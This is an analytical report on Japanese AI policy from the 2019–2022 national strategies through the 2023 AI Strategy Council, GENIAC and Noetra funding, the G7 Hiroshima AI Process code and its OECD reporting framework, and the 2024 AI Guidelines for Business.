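# Japan's AI policy after the 2019–2022 strategies: the 2023 AI Strategy Council and the road to the AI Promotion Act

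## The strategies of 2019 to 2022, and whether they prepared Japan for generative AI

Japan's government has published AI strategies since 2017, and in 2025 it passed its first law specifically on AI. Between 2019 and 2022 it guided the field through a series of national strategies, from AI Strategy 2019 to AI Strategy 2022. These gave ministries long lists of tasks in schools, laboratories, hospitals and farms, but placed no legal duties on companies. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, seven months after the last strategy. By May 2023 the government had a new expert panel, the AI Strategy Council, and people had begun to debate whether the earlier strategies had prepared Japan for generative AI.

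Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, produces text, images, sound or code. Most such products use a foundation model, a large model that developers train on broad data and can adapt to many tasks. Soft law means guidelines, principles and codes that no court or regulator enforces directly, while hard law means binding legislation, usually backed by penalties or orders. Japan had chosen soft law for AI before ChatGPT appeared. In *Norms in New Technological Domains*, a paper for a Washington think tank, Ichikawa (2025) dates the confirmation of that choice to January 2022, when the industry ministry issued non-binding guidelines on how companies should govern their AI.

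### AI Strategy 2019

In March 2019, before publishing its AI strategy, the government issued its *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, which names three values (dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability) and seven principles: human-centricity, education, privacy, security, fair competition, fairness with accountability and transparency, and innovation. The document applies the principles to "highly complex information systems in general" rather than defining AI tightly. That breadth helps explain why later governments could keep the text in force when the technology changed, but it also means the text gives developers little day-to-day guidance.

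The Integrated Innovation Strategy Promotion Council, a body of cabinet ministers, adopted AI Strategy 2019 on 11 June 2019. *ＡＩ戦略 2019* (2020), the council's text as updated a year later, states in its opening pages that Japan was not necessarily competitive enough in AI and had fallen behind while American and Chinese companies fought for supremacy. The strategy set four goals for Japan: to train more people for the AI era, relative to its population, than any other country; to lead in applying AI to "real-world industries"; to develop technology for a diverse and sustainable society; and to build international networks for research and education.

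The second goal was economic and concerned real-world industries, such as medicine, farming, logistics and manufacturing, whose value comes from contact with people, nature or machines. Ministers estimated that to match American, German and French labour productivity in about ten years, Japan would have to raise its own by more than 6 percent a year in nominal terms. They left services that exist almost wholly online, such as social media and e-commerce, for later study, and the 2022 strategy repeated that sentence nearly word for word. A chatbot is such a service, so the product that disrupted Japanese policy in 2023 came from a part of the economy that ministers had twice put off studying.

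Education received the most precise targets, with 2025 as the year for meeting them.

| Group | Target per year |
|---|---|
| High school graduates (all) | about 1 million with basic literacy in mathematics, data science and AI |
| University and technical college graduates (all) | about 500,000 with beginner-level skills |
| University and technical college graduates who can apply AI in their own field | about 250,000 |
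| People able to innovate with AI and compete internationally | about 2,000, including about 100 of the very top rank |
| Working adults in retraining | about 1 million |

### Numbered measures and yearly checks

Under the goals, the strategies listed the measures that officials worked from, each with a number, usually a deadline, and a tag naming the ministries in charge. A fairly typical example is measure II-1-20-031 in the 2020 edition, which called for spreading certified courses in mathematics, data science and AI through universities and technical colleges by fiscal 2021 (Japan's fiscal year starts in April). Its tag listed the government's science and technology council, the education ministry and the industry ministry. A year later the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across ministries, recorded in *「ＡＩ戦略 2021」別紙（案）*, the draft annex to the 2021 edition, that applications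 for certification had opened. It marked the measure "continued" and renumbered it II-1-21-030. By July 2022, the office had rated it "on plan", with 78 courses certified, in *「ＡＩ戦略 2021」の取組状況詳細* (2022), a measure-by-measure status report.

The first yearly check of the 2019 strategy came in June 2020. The figures in the Cabinet Office's *「ＡＩ戦略２０１９」フォローアップ（案）* (2020) add up to 221 measures across policy areas, and ministries had made progress on 218 of them. Of the 89 measures due by the end of March 2020, 77 were on plan. Research had the lowest share on plan, at 11 of 16.

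These high scores mostly recorded activity, so a ministry could complete most of its list without anyone finding out whether Japan had become better at AI. In the July 2022 report, the Cabinet Office gave an "on plan" rating to a measure to promote teaching materials on probability, statistics and linear algebra, citing a briefing at which officials had told prefectural education boards about the materials. The report does not record whether any teacher used them. Other entries had stronger evidence, such as the 51,061 people who took a government training course on productivity in fiscal 2021, against a target of 39,500.

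### AI Strategy 2022

The Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) describes the 2021 and 2022 editions as revisions of the 2019 strategy. The 2021 edition added a goal on pandemics and disasters. The 2022 edition developed that goal in detail after discussion by a panel led by Hiroaki Kitano of Sony Computer Science Laboratories, according to Cabinet Office minutes. The Cabinet Office's English translation, *AI Strategy 2022* (2022), is dated 22 April 2022.

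After an introduction on goals, the strategy has three parts. The first deals with imminent crises, and its main project is the digital twin, a virtual copy of a physical system that planners can use to run simulations. In the ministerial council's draft, *ＡＩ戦略 2022（案）* (2022), the twin would link weather and earthquake models with damage forecasts, the movement of people, rescue work, power and water supply, and shelters. It would update as a disaster unfolded. This part also covers cross-border data networks, AI for the environment and "responsible AI", meaning AI that people can explain and trust.

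The second part, on the use of AI in society, aimed to make AI more reliable, improve data, supply skilled people, widen the use of AI inside government, and combine AI with fields where Japan was already strong. The third part, "AI for everything" ("AI for all" in the English translation), continued the older programme of education and research.

The draft is more sharply critical than most outsiders were at the time. Ministers wrote that the pandemic had exposed an "unbelievable" slowness in Japan's digitalisation, in both government and business. Officials still passed information on paper, and nobody was sure who owned which data. The ministers called these problems that came before AI. They also conceded that the country could not yet fully feel the effects of the 2019 measures on skills, competitiveness and research.

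The Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ戦略2022（案）概要* (2022), the minister's outline of the draft strategy, named deep learning as a priority field, particularly for recognising images and processing language. The plan, though, was for companies to use such systems. In the council's draft, ministers told firms that they did not have to develop AI themselves and could buy it or borrow useful parts of existing business models. That was sensible advice for a factory or an insurer, but it did little to prepare Japan to build its own foundation models, which it would soon want to do.

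Ichikawa found that only 2.5 percent of the sentences in AI Strategy 2022 dealt with AI governance, compared with 24 percent in Britain's national strategy, 26 percent on the US government's AI website and 65 percent in the European Commission's white paper. The comparison is rough because the Commission wrote its white paper largely to prepare regulation, and Japan kept its own governance work in separate guidelines. Even so, the gap with Britain is wide, and the British document was also a national strategy.

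### Two verdicts in April 2023

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, the Cabinet Office reported on the first year of AI Strategy 2022. *「ＡＩ戦略2022」の進捗状況* (2023) found steady work towards every goal, with one weak spot in digital twins, where officials saw room to do more and move faster. The strongest results were in education. University and college courses certified at literacy level rose from 78 to 217 between March 2022 and March 2023. Another 68 were certified at the next level, which teaches students to apply AI in their own subject. The number of companies supporting the scheme rose from 66 to 165.

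The Cabinet Office's July 2022 report had put the number of supporting companies in March 2022 at 53, not 66. The number therefore either tripled or grew two and a half times, depending on which starting figure is used. Support could also mean very little, since only 21 of the 53 had offered to help with teaching by supplying problems, data or instructors.

The April 2023 report does not mention generative AI, but this does not prove that officials had overlooked ChatGPT. They were checking progress against goals fixed in April 2022, and the report was only one of the papers for its meeting. The projects they chose to list are more telling. Under language technology, they reported better simultaneous interpretation and a method that halved errors in identifying which language a speaker was using. This research was useful, but it belonged to an older line of work than the general-purpose models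 then drawing public attention.

The ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) reached a different conclusion in the same month. Its AI white paper called for a new national strategy, only a year after ministers had adopted the last one. Both assessments could be right, because the Cabinet Office had examined whether ministries were doing what the plan required, while the party considered whether Japan still had the right plan.

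### Testing the two views

The official case is strongest on education, although even there the figures somewhat overstate progress. The scheme certifies courses, and the number of courses does not show how many of the 500,000 yearly graduates took one. Japan has about 800 universities, as well as junior and technical colleges, so most institutions had no certified course in March 2023, when there were 217, though some of them will have taught the subject anyway.

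Timing matters more, because the strategy's educational half could not have prepared Japan for 2023, however well ministries ran it. Informatics I, the high school subject at the base of the programme, became compulsory starting with pupils who entered in April 2022, and they left school in March 2025. When ChatGPT came out, nobody who had gone through the full programme was at work or even at university. It is a little unfair to hold this against a plan with a target year of 2025.

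The critics have the stronger case on Japan's capacity to build AI. Watanabe (2025) listed reasons why Japan lags in *AIの現状と課題*, a set of slides on the state of AI. Shoji Watanabe is a Cabinet Office official, but he marked the slides as containing personal views, so they are not government policy. He attributed the lag in development to too little investment, too few skilled people, a failed attempt to pick priorities and concentrate on them, weak systems thinking, the Japanese language, a shortage of training data and national caution. He attributed the lag in use to unclear benefits, fear of malfunction and a lack of in-house IT staff, since Japanese companies mostly commission their software from outside.

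Skills were the only item on that list that the strategies had addressed directly. Investment is easier to check, because Watanabe also reproduced the government's AI spending by year. The regular budget did not grow under the strategies. It was ¥117.8 billion in fiscal 2019, dipped, and recovered to ¥113.8 billion in fiscal 2023. It did not jump until fiscal 2025, when it reached ¥196.9 billion. Extra mid-year budgets varied far more. They came to ¥258.0 billion in fiscal 2019 and ¥313.4 billion in fiscal 2020, fell to about ¥45 billion in each of the next two years, and rose again to ¥317.9 billion in fiscal 2023. These totals leave out some programmes whose AI share officials could not separate, but they show that the government budgeted large sums for AI both before and after ChatGPT, though in bursts.

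The later budgets also show a shift in spending towards building AI models. The extra budget for fiscal 2024 included ¥11.9 billion for data to train Japanese large language models, the text-based kind of foundation model. The regular budget for fiscal 2025 gave a much smaller sum, ¥1.05 billion, to continue the spread of university courses in data science and AI across the country.

Ichikawa adds a cause within the government that Watanabe does not list. Only the communications and industry ministries had real expertise in AI, and even theirs was limited. The Cabinet Office, which wrote the strategies, relied on staff on short transfers, mostly from those two ministries. Ichikawa blames this arrangement for the repeated rewriting of the strategy.

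One part of the 2019 bet, the focus on "real-world industries", has held up better than the critics allowed. Watanabe expected Japan to struggle to compete on the size of general-purpose models. He saw better chances in areas close to that focus: small, efficient models, specialised models for fields with good data, and AI for robots, though he warned that competition there was getting fiercer.

Japan was still trying to address a shortage of AI experts in 2026. In April, the LDP prepared a proposal to train more than 3,000 of them over five years, according to Asia Business Daily's *LDP to Invest 1 Trillion Yen in AI Development Over 5 Years*, which cited Kyodo News. The 2019 strategy had aimed for about 2,000 high-level people every year by 2025, or 10,000 over five years at that rate. The party may have had a narrower group in mind, since its proposal concerned AI for science. But there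 would have been little reason to announce a smaller target if the earlier one had produced the experts Japan needed.

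## The AI Strategy Council and its Tentative Summary of May 2023

The LDP called for a new national strategy in April 2023. The government instead set up two groups, one of officials and one of outside experts. By the end of May, the experts had agreed on the Tentative Summary, a 17-page paper on what generative AI had changed and what Japan should do about it.

On 24 April, before the Council's first meeting, the officials of the AI Strategy Team met for 25 minutes under Hideki Murai, a special adviser to the Prime Minister. The Team's minutes list people from the Cabinet Office, the Digital Agency, the communications, education and industry ministries, the cybersecurity centre and the privacy regulator. They discussed what civil servants should watch for when using ChatGPT, how ministries might use it, and how to prepare for a meeting of G7 digital ministers.

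The AI Strategy Council followed on 11 May. According to JST's *Government's first AI Strategy Council meeting* (2023), the government formed it by reorganising the AI Strategy Implementation Council. Yutaka Matsuo, an engineering professor at the University of Tokyo, took the chair. Arisa Ema, who works on AI governance, and Yoshihiro Kawahara, another engineer, came from the same university. Shinichi Yamaguchi was an economist at the International University of Japan, and Atsushi Okada was a lawyer in private practice. The other three members ran companies. Hiroaki Kitano of Sony Research had led the panel behind the disaster plans in AI Strategy 2022. Yohei Sadoshima headed Cork, an agency for manga artists and novelists, and Kunihiro Tanaka headed Sakura Internet, which sells cloud computing. Nobody on the council represented workers or consumers, and Tanaka's company stood to gain if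 the state paid for more computing power.

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida attended the first meeting. According to the Council's minutes, AI戦略会議 (2023), he said that no country was relying wholly on promotion or wholly on regulation, and that each was looking for its own balance. He asked Murai's Team to work quickly on both the benefits and the risks. He wanted the results to feed into the government's innovation and economic plans, and into the international rules that Japan hoped to shape as chair of the G7.

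Officials had prepared an issues paper on AI use, risks and development, in which they asked whether Japan had fallen behind in using and building AI. For use, they relied on a 2018 Boston Consulting Group survey. For development, they included a chart of models' parameter counts. Parameters are the adjustable numbers a model learns in training. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion, while models from the Japanese developers ABEJA and rinna had 13 billion and 1.3 billion. A Japanese-language version of HyperCLOVA, from South Korea's Naver, had 82 billion.

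The members met again on 26 May. They spent an hour with ministers, then two hours alone revising and finalising the draft. The minutes, AI戦略会議 (2023), do not show what they changed.

### What the members agreed

The AI Strategic Council's *Tentative Summary of AI Issues* was expert advice to the government and was not binding. The official English outline describes the council as "maintaining the base of strategies and principles of the past", meaning AI Strategy 2022 and the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI. The full Japanese text says an addition was necessary because anyone could now make material that deceives people, and because the use of generative AI was growing explosively worldwide.

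The council's members did not examine whether the earlier strategies had left Japan badly placed. Parts of the Tentative Summary are close to cheerleading. The members relay an opinion that writing prompts suits the Japanese because it takes ingenuity, and they count the much-loved cartoon robots Doraemon and Astro Boy among the nation's intangible assets.

The council's members were more systematic about risk. They said that developers, providers and users should begin by assessing their own risks and governing themselves. Where a risk had already appeared and existing laws or guidelines could deal with it, the government should act at once, for instance by making those rules better known. Where existing law might fall short, the government should consider a response and look at what other countries were doing. It should also keep watch for future risks. The members therefore placed new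 legislation late in the order but did not rule it out.

| Risk | Main response |
|---|---|
| Leaks of confidential information and misuse of personal data | Developers and providers disclose how they handle data |
| Easier and more skilful crime | Existing laws on fraud, unauthorised computer access, weapons and drugs |
| Disinformation that unsettles society | Existing Penal Code offences, plus technology to detect fakes |
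| More sophisticated cyberattacks | Government collects and shares cases; defenders use AI too |
| Generative AI in schools | Education ministry guidelines, due before the summer |
| Copyright infringement | Government explains current law, then experts sort the open questions |
| Unemployment | Government gathers research and considers retraining |

The members conceded that outsiders might find it hard to check whether a company was strictly following its own data policy. This is a problem for the whole approach because it starts with self-assessment. They mentioned third-party certification and audits, but only as models for officials to consult when revising guidelines.

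### Disinformation and copyright

The members feared that disinformation spread through fake images and accounts would sway elections, damage a party's image or get into news reports. They relied on the Penal Code offences of damaging someone's credit or obstructing business by deception (Article 233), obstructing business by force (Article 234) and defamation (Article 230). These offences protect the reputation or work of particular people and organisations, so they suit a faked confession by a named candidate better than many false pictures that mislead voters about an issue.

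One member recalled that AI-made images of flooding in Shizuoka had spread on social media in 2022. To use Article 233 of the Penal Code against whoever posted them, a prosecutor would have to show that the images had disrupted somebody's work, such as a rescue service's. For cases the Code did not cover, the members proposed only studying foreign practice and researching detection. Sanae Takaichi, then the science minister and later Prime Minister, gave a more concrete model at the second meeting, saying she had heard that in Taiwan officials, companies and experts worked together to correct fake news within two hours.

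As JST explains, existing copyright law in principle lets developers in Japan collect and copy works for training without the rights holder's permission. The ordinary rules apply to output, so a person who posts or sells an AI-made image infringes copyright if the image is similar to an existing work and based on it, and some cases carry criminal penalties. The Council's members wanted the government to start by explaining this law carefully. They left open, for later discussion with experts, when AI output counts as a copyrighted work, when its use infringes copyright, and when training itself unfairly harms rights holders.

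Okada thought the law was broadly right, but in his paper for the second meeting he asked whether it had achieved its purpose. Japan's AI industry lagged even though people called the country a "machine learning paradise", and he wondered whether the law had simply helped foreign AI companies and harmed Japanese publishers and studios. The question is serious because a permissive training rule most benefits whoever has the most computing power. Okada raised the idea of a scheme to pay rights holders but doubted that it belonged in copyright law. He also warned against relying too much on guidelines of uncertain status, because the courts make the final decision.

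### The argument over binding rules

The minutes don't name speakers, so only the papers members submitted show who held which view. At the first meeting, one member said that treating the issue as a simple choice between regulating and not regulating was rather unproductive. The member argued that reasonable binding rules against grave threats to human rights, security or democracy could make business more predictable, and so help companies as well as the public. Okada made the same case in his paper and added seven questions for drafters of such rules, including which AI counts as high-risk and how Japan would enforce its law against companies abroad. Enforcement abroad was probably the hardest of these questions for Japan, because most of the leading products were foreign.

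Another member wanted to use soft law as far as possible, in step with other countries, and to work out first what existing law could not handle. Yamaguchi objected to strict law, arguing in his paper that strong measures such as bans would discourage proper uses and still fail to stop people using AI, so problems would move to places where they were harder to see. He also wanted the authorities to enforce existing law as strictly as they could, and he was prepared to consider special treatment for disasters and elections. Okada similarly worried that compulsory "made with AI" labels might just push fakes underground.

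Neither man offered evidence for this effect, and it seems more likely with some rules than with others. Someone who makes fake images at home can ignore a labelling rule or switch to a tool that doesn't add labels. A company that trains large models needs data centres and paying customers, so it cannot easily hide. The argument is therefore stronger against rules on users than against duties on big developers, but Yamaguchi did not distinguish between the two.

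In the final text, the members warned against getting stuck in a choice between hard law and soft law, which is nearly Okada's wording, but their order of responses is closer to what Yamaguchi wanted.

One member told the first meeting that people who write safety rules without a large language model of their own can only observe a black box, and may hold back useful technology by mistake. Researchers were saying that new abilities emerged in models above GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, so the member argued that Japan should build at least one model of that size, study how it worked and base policy on the experience.

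The argument is weaker than it seems. Drug regulators do not make drugs, and a member mentioned that some people at a recent World Economic Forum meeting wanted AI to go through something like drug approval before release. Model size was also a poor target, since the same member said researchers were already turning to compact models that could match or beat much larger ones. A stronger version of the argument is that a government will struggle to hire experienced evaluators if nobody in the country has trained a large model.

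### Why computing power and data came first

The members considered staying out of AI a risk in its own right. They wrote that Japan might not understand the technology's dangers if it took no part in development. Without competitive developers of its own, it would pay foreign companies more and more, and might lose access to their services. If companies and individuals did not use AI, Japanese productivity would fall behind.

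The concern about payments stems from Japan's digital deficit, the amount by which its spending on foreign digital services exceeds its earnings from selling its own. The Tentative Summary puts the deficit at about ¥4 trillion. One member had cited ¥4.7 trillion at the first meeting, and Tanaka, in his paper for the second, gave about ¥3 trillion for IT services and a forecast of ¥8 trillion for cloud services alone in 2030. The figures probably cover different things.

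A deficit does not prove harm. One member complained that a ChatGPT subscription sent $20 a month out of the country, but a company that saves more than that in work still gains. The danger of losing access is a better reason to build AI at home, but the members mentioned it only in half a sentence.

The members called computing power and data "most important" for the government. Japanese developers needed far more computing power than the country could supply and faced worldwide competition for it. The state was also too slow to develop models itself. JST describes a budget cycle in which ministries request money in the summer and start the project the following year, and one member expected the field to look completely different a year or two into any state project. Computing power stays useful whichever model design succeeds, so the government could pay for it and leave the models to companies.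 In return, the members wanted companies that took public support to accept more responsibility for transparency and reliability.

Tanaka added that American internet companies had built computing systems for their own services, sold capacity to others and put the profits into AI, and that few Japanese companies had been big enough to do this. The members wanted public bodies to open their data to Japanese developers, and national research institutes to assemble more material in Japanese. Tanaka warned that good Japanese data would mostly help foreign companies unless Japan learned to build models at the same time.

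### From GENIAC to Noetra

The Council continued to meet after the Tentative Summary, and seven of its eight original members attended the ninth meeting in May 2024 (AI戦略会議, 2024). By then the industry ministry was paying for computing power through GENIAC, the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge, which began in February 2024. The ministry slides *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ* (Tsuruoka, 2025) describe three rounds of six months each. In the first, developers concentrated on basic skills, and the ministry favoured projects that would publish their know-how. Later rounds also covered the cost of preparing data and moved towards models for practical use in particular fields. Separate grants went to companies collecting data that developers lacked, such as call-centre speech, medical images and robot movements.

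The ministry counts more than 300 people who gained experience building models in the first round. This is the best evidence in GENIAC's favour, since part of Japan's problem was a lack of such people. Tsuruoka also mentions world-class results but gives no test scores.

In the first round, the only computing costs companies could claim were fees for Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. That may well have been the quickest way to get chips, but it initially increased payments abroad, which the policy was partly intended to reduce. The ministry later opened the scheme to any provider. It put the digital deficit for 2024 at ¥6.7 trillion, although a programme in its first year could hardly have changed that figure.

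On 30 June 2026, the industry ministry announced ¥387.3 billion for a domestic foundation model to control robots, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to provide aid for domestic AI development project* (2026). This first instalment is nearly twice the government's regular AI budget for fiscal 2025. Chen (2026), in *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative as SoftBank consortium targets physical AI*, puts the total at up to ¥1 trillion over five years, with later payments tied to progress. The government also wants 10 million AI-equipped robots at work by 2040, according to CNA's *Japan plans sovereign AI model, 10 million AI robots* (2026).

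The money goes to Noetra, a company whose core investors are SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda. NEC's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* (2026) gives the partners' timetable. They aim to start in fiscal 2026 with a model that reasons and handles Japanese well, add images, video and audio by fiscal 2028, and have AI that understands physical space by fiscal 2030. To do this, they plan to open a computing centre with about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips in June 2028.

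The plan has clear weaknesses when measured against the Council's 2023 advice. The Council wanted more computing power as fast as possible, but this centre will open five years later, with American chips that may no longer be the newest. The members also hoped to speed up many companies at once, while the ministry is now betting very heavily on one group. The record is not encouraging, since Watanabe had named a failed attempt to pick priorities as one cause of Japan's lag.

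The plan also has strengths. Tying payments to progress limits the loss if Noetra fails. Many of its 44 investors are manufacturers with factories where the models can be tried, and Japan can compete in robotics without having to build a better chatbot than ChatGPT. But Noetra began full-scale research only in July 2026, so it is too early to judge the plan by its results.

### Who uses AI in Japan

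The Council had been just as worried about low use of AI. 日本時事新聞's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示* (2026) gives figures on AI use that the Cabinet Office presented to a later expert panel in October 2026, taken from a web survey of 96,156 workers in July 2025.

| Sector | Workers whose employer uses or is trying generative AI |
|---|---|
| Information and communications | 46.8% |
| Finance | 38.5% |
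| Energy | 32.3% |
| Manufacturing | 30.5% |
| Government | 25.6% |
| Education | 20.6% |
| Construction | 17.7% |
| Logistics and transport | 12.4% |
| Medicine and care | 8.9% |

These percentages are based on a broad definition of adoption, which includes workplaces that were only running trials or where only volunteers used the tools. They are also more than a year old, and use has probably grown since. The ranking of sectors is more informative. Medicine and logistics come last, although both are badly short of workers and were among the real-world industries in which AI Strategy 2019 aimed for Japan to lead.

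Officials also showed the panel figures on how people use Claude, the AI model from the American company Anthropic, as of February 2026. Use in Japan was above the world average in computing and office jobs and below it in transport and food service. This pattern matches the survey, though the officials noted that data on one company's product give only a limited picture of a whole economy.

The officials acknowledged that some sectors were behind other countries even in introducing AI, and suggested a short-term plan for care, transport and construction by the end of 2026. A Japanese foundation model would do little for some of this work. For medicine, they gave the example of AI that helps draft nursing records and referral letters, which hospitals can get without waiting for Noetra.

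## The case for voluntary rules: the Hiroshima AI Process and the business guidelines

In May 2023 the AI Strategy Council gave priority to self-assessment by companies and left new legislation for later. Over the following year the government followed that approach with two sets of voluntary rules. It led the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7 talks that produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. At home, two ministries issued the AI Guidelines for Business.

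### Why the government preferred soft law

Supporters of voluntary rules start from the fact that AI crosses borders. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (Akinai, 2026) reports that the French chair of an October 2026 meeting of G7 digital ministers called the opportunities and risks of the most capable models "inherently global". The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), dated three weeks later, adds that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone.

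This is a reason for international rules, but not for voluntary ones, since governments can also sign treaties. The better reason for voluntary rules is that G7 members regulate differently. In 2023 the EU was negotiating a binding AI Act, while the US government was collecting voluntary commitments from its leading AI companies. Neither side was likely to adopt the other's system, but both could accept a code that left enforcement to each government. Takeaki Matsumoto, then the communications minister, told the Council that shared principles would help make national rules interoperable, so that a company following one country's rules would have less to redo in another. Ichikawa adds a motive specific to Japan. It cannot set standards through market power, as the United States can, or drive global standardisation, as the EU can, so its way to gain influence was to broker agreement on core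 principles.

The government's other argument is speed. Japan's "agile governance" means issuing rules early and revising them often. In March 2026, the organisers of an industry ministry panel said in their opening remarks that this approach, based on soft law, was attracting attention worldwide because it combined transparency and accountability with innovation.

Japan's main business federation, Keidanren, also favored voluntary rules. Its 2023 paper, *AI Utilization Strategy II*, asked the government to respect voluntary efforts and avoid excessive demands on developers, but accepted "appropriate" regulation of AI that affects human life or human rights.

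In September 2023, one Council member made a more unusual case for guidelines. The member said that people in some industries wanted to use AI but held back for fear of a public backlash, and that a simple official text listing acceptable uses would help them defend their decision to use it. On this view, guidelines encourage AI use as well as restrain it, which is harder to do with a list of prohibitions.

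### From the summit to the code

G7 leaders launched the process at their Hiroshima summit in May 2023, and officials held the first working group meeting on 30 May. In August, Matsumoto told the Council at its fourth meeting that ministers would meet online in September and leaders in the autumn, according to the Cabinet Office's minutes, *第4回 AI戦略会議 議事要旨* (2023). In between, Japan would consult other governments and companies at the Internet Governance Forum in Kyoto on 9 October. Ministers would then meet again before the end of the year. The Council's members also discussed Japan's plans for the talks, but the minutes omit their comments.

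The G7 kept to the plan. On 7 September, ministers agreed to prepare guiding principles for everyone involved with AI and a code of conduct for developers. In an October statement, G7 leaders welcomed the code and a first set of principles, and promised to review both as the technology changed (G7, 2023). On 1 December, ministers endorsed the full package. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, call it the first such package that the G7's democratic leaders had agreed on.

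The G7 took about seven months to agree on the Hiroshima framework, finishing in December 2023. EU negotiators reached a provisional deal on their AI Act that same month, more than two and a half years after the European Commission had proposed it. The comparison supports the argument that voluntary rules can be agreed faster, but it somewhat overstates the G7's achievement, because governments have less to dispute when a text isn't binding.

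### What the code asks of a developer

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* lists 11 actions for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. Under the code, developers should have both their own staff and independent outsiders test a system before release, using methods that include red-teaming, in which testers attack the system to find its weaknesses. Testers should check whether the system could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons or with cyberattacks, copy itself or train other models, discriminate, spread disinformation, or set off a chain reaction that could affect a whole city.

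Under the code, the developer should watch for misuse, incidents and new weaknesses after release, and could offer prizes to outsiders who report flaws. The developer should also publish a transparency report for every significant new release, covering the system's safety evaluations, limits, suitable and unsuitable uses, and red-teaming results. Where technically feasible, it should mark AI-made content, for example with a watermark that identifies the model or service that produced it. Other actions cover protecting model weights (the files that hold a trained model), sharing incident reports, and safeguarding personal data and copyright.

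The list of risks has aged well, since it included self-copying models and tool use in 2023, when most of the public was thinking about chatbots. The duties are loose. Many carry a phrase such as "as appropriate", and the code tells developers not to release systems that pose substantial risks to safety but gives no measure of "substantial". The G7 also presented the code as a stopgap, to follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches", so its members had not agreed that voluntary rules would always be enough.

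### From one commitment to a published report

The G7 had promised tools for monitoring the code, and in 2024 it asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich democracies, to design one. The OECD turned the 11 actions into a questionnaire of 39 questions in seven sections, tested it that summer and opened it to organisations in February 2025. Each organisation writes its own answers, and the OECD publishes them in full under the organisation's name. The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026. It says the new version is simpler for small companies and covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human help (OECD, 2026).

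Answers on the code's first action, to identify and evaluate risks, illustrate what the reporting produces. The questionnaire includes a question on how organisations look for risks specific to agents. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, a staff analysis from December 2026, covers the first 31 reports under the new version. Of the 31 organisations, 26 build or deploy agents, and 20 of those described specific practices for finding agent-specific risks. Eight went further and said they assess the whole system around a model, including the tools, data and memory it can reach. One company with fewer than ten staff wrote that, for every AI tool, it looks at what other software the tool can connect to and how much the tool could do on its own.

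That answer helps a customer decide whether to trust the company, but it does not show what the company found or whether it has ever rejected a tool. The standard question does expose a gap, however, since six organisations that work with agents described no specific way of finding the risks.

The OECD's form is less suited to the third action, the transparency report on each major release, because it mostly concerns an organisation's general practices. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) found that 13 of the first 24 reports described company-wide practices, 10 mixed these with details of particular models, and one focused more on models. Developers may publish their test results elsewhere, and a third of the reports relied heavily on links, but anyone checking this commitment has to leave the OECD's site and search the company's own.

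### Who reports and who does not

By the end of November 2026, the OECD had published 60 reports, including second reports from 16 organisations.

| Country | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026, to 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Others | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 25 | 35 |

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft reported in both years. Meta, xAI and France's Mistral have never reported, and neither has any Chinese developer. The OECD accepts reports only from organisations based in its member countries, in members of a related AI partnership or in places that have adopted its AI recommendation, which probably makes most Chinese companies ineligible. Meta and xAI are eligible because they are based in the United States, an OECD member.

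Most of the growth came from France, which chaired the G7 in 2026, and much of it came from small companies. This serves the aim of wider participation but adds little information about the most dangerous systems, which few companies can build. Japan's total fell slightly because SoftBank, Preferred Networks and ABEJA did not report again and only two newcomers joined.

Organisations have a mixed record of keeping their promises to report. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* (2025) names 13 developers that pledged at the launch to take part. All 13 did so within the year, 12 by the end of April and Amazon in October. More than 50 organisations made the same pledge for version 2.0 in May 2026, but only about 20 had a new report listed six months later. Amazon, SoftBank and Mistral were among those that did not. The missing reports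 may just be late, since the OECD accepts them at any time and will use those that arrive by 15 January 2027 in its next study.

### The Friends Group

Japan also wanted support from outside the G7. In May 2024, Prime Minister Kishida launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group in Paris with 49 countries and regions, according to Newsday. The group had 55 members by September 2025 and 70 by August 2026 (69 countries and the EU). A parallel community of companies and international organisations grew from 26 members in October 2025 to 52 a year later.

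Membership requires little of countries. They join by supporting "the spirit" of the process, and the action plan they adopted in Tokyo in March 2026 is voluntary. According to the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026), 34 of the 66 members at the time took part. The group gives Japan a wide audience, including many countries with no AI law of their own, but its size does not show how developers behave. Akinai similarly argues that a larger group will not by itself lead to more reporting.

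The G7 still uses the Hiroshima process. In October 2026 the G7's French chair listed the reporting framework among the existing work that members could use to manage the most capable models. Because the G7 is using the existing process, Japan does not have to compete over who would design and lead a new body.

### The AI Guidelines for Business

On 8 September 2023, the day after the G7 ministers met, officials showed the Council an outline of new guidelines for companies in Japan. The communications ministry had already issued guidelines on developing AI (2017) and on using it (2019), and the industry ministry had issued governance guidelines in 2022. One member warned that following these too closely would produce a repetitive patchwork. The same member wanted the drafters to draw on foreign work so that the new rules would not make sense only in Japan.

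The communications and industry ministries published a draft in December, took public comments from 20 January to 19 February 2024, and issued version 1.0 on 19 April. Their overview, *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.0版）概要* (2024), names the Tentative Summary as the starting point and the Hiroshima talks as a major influence. The guidelines address companies that develop AI, companies that provide it in products or services, and companies that use it in their work. The main text explains the aims and principles, and a longer appendix suggests how to carry them out.

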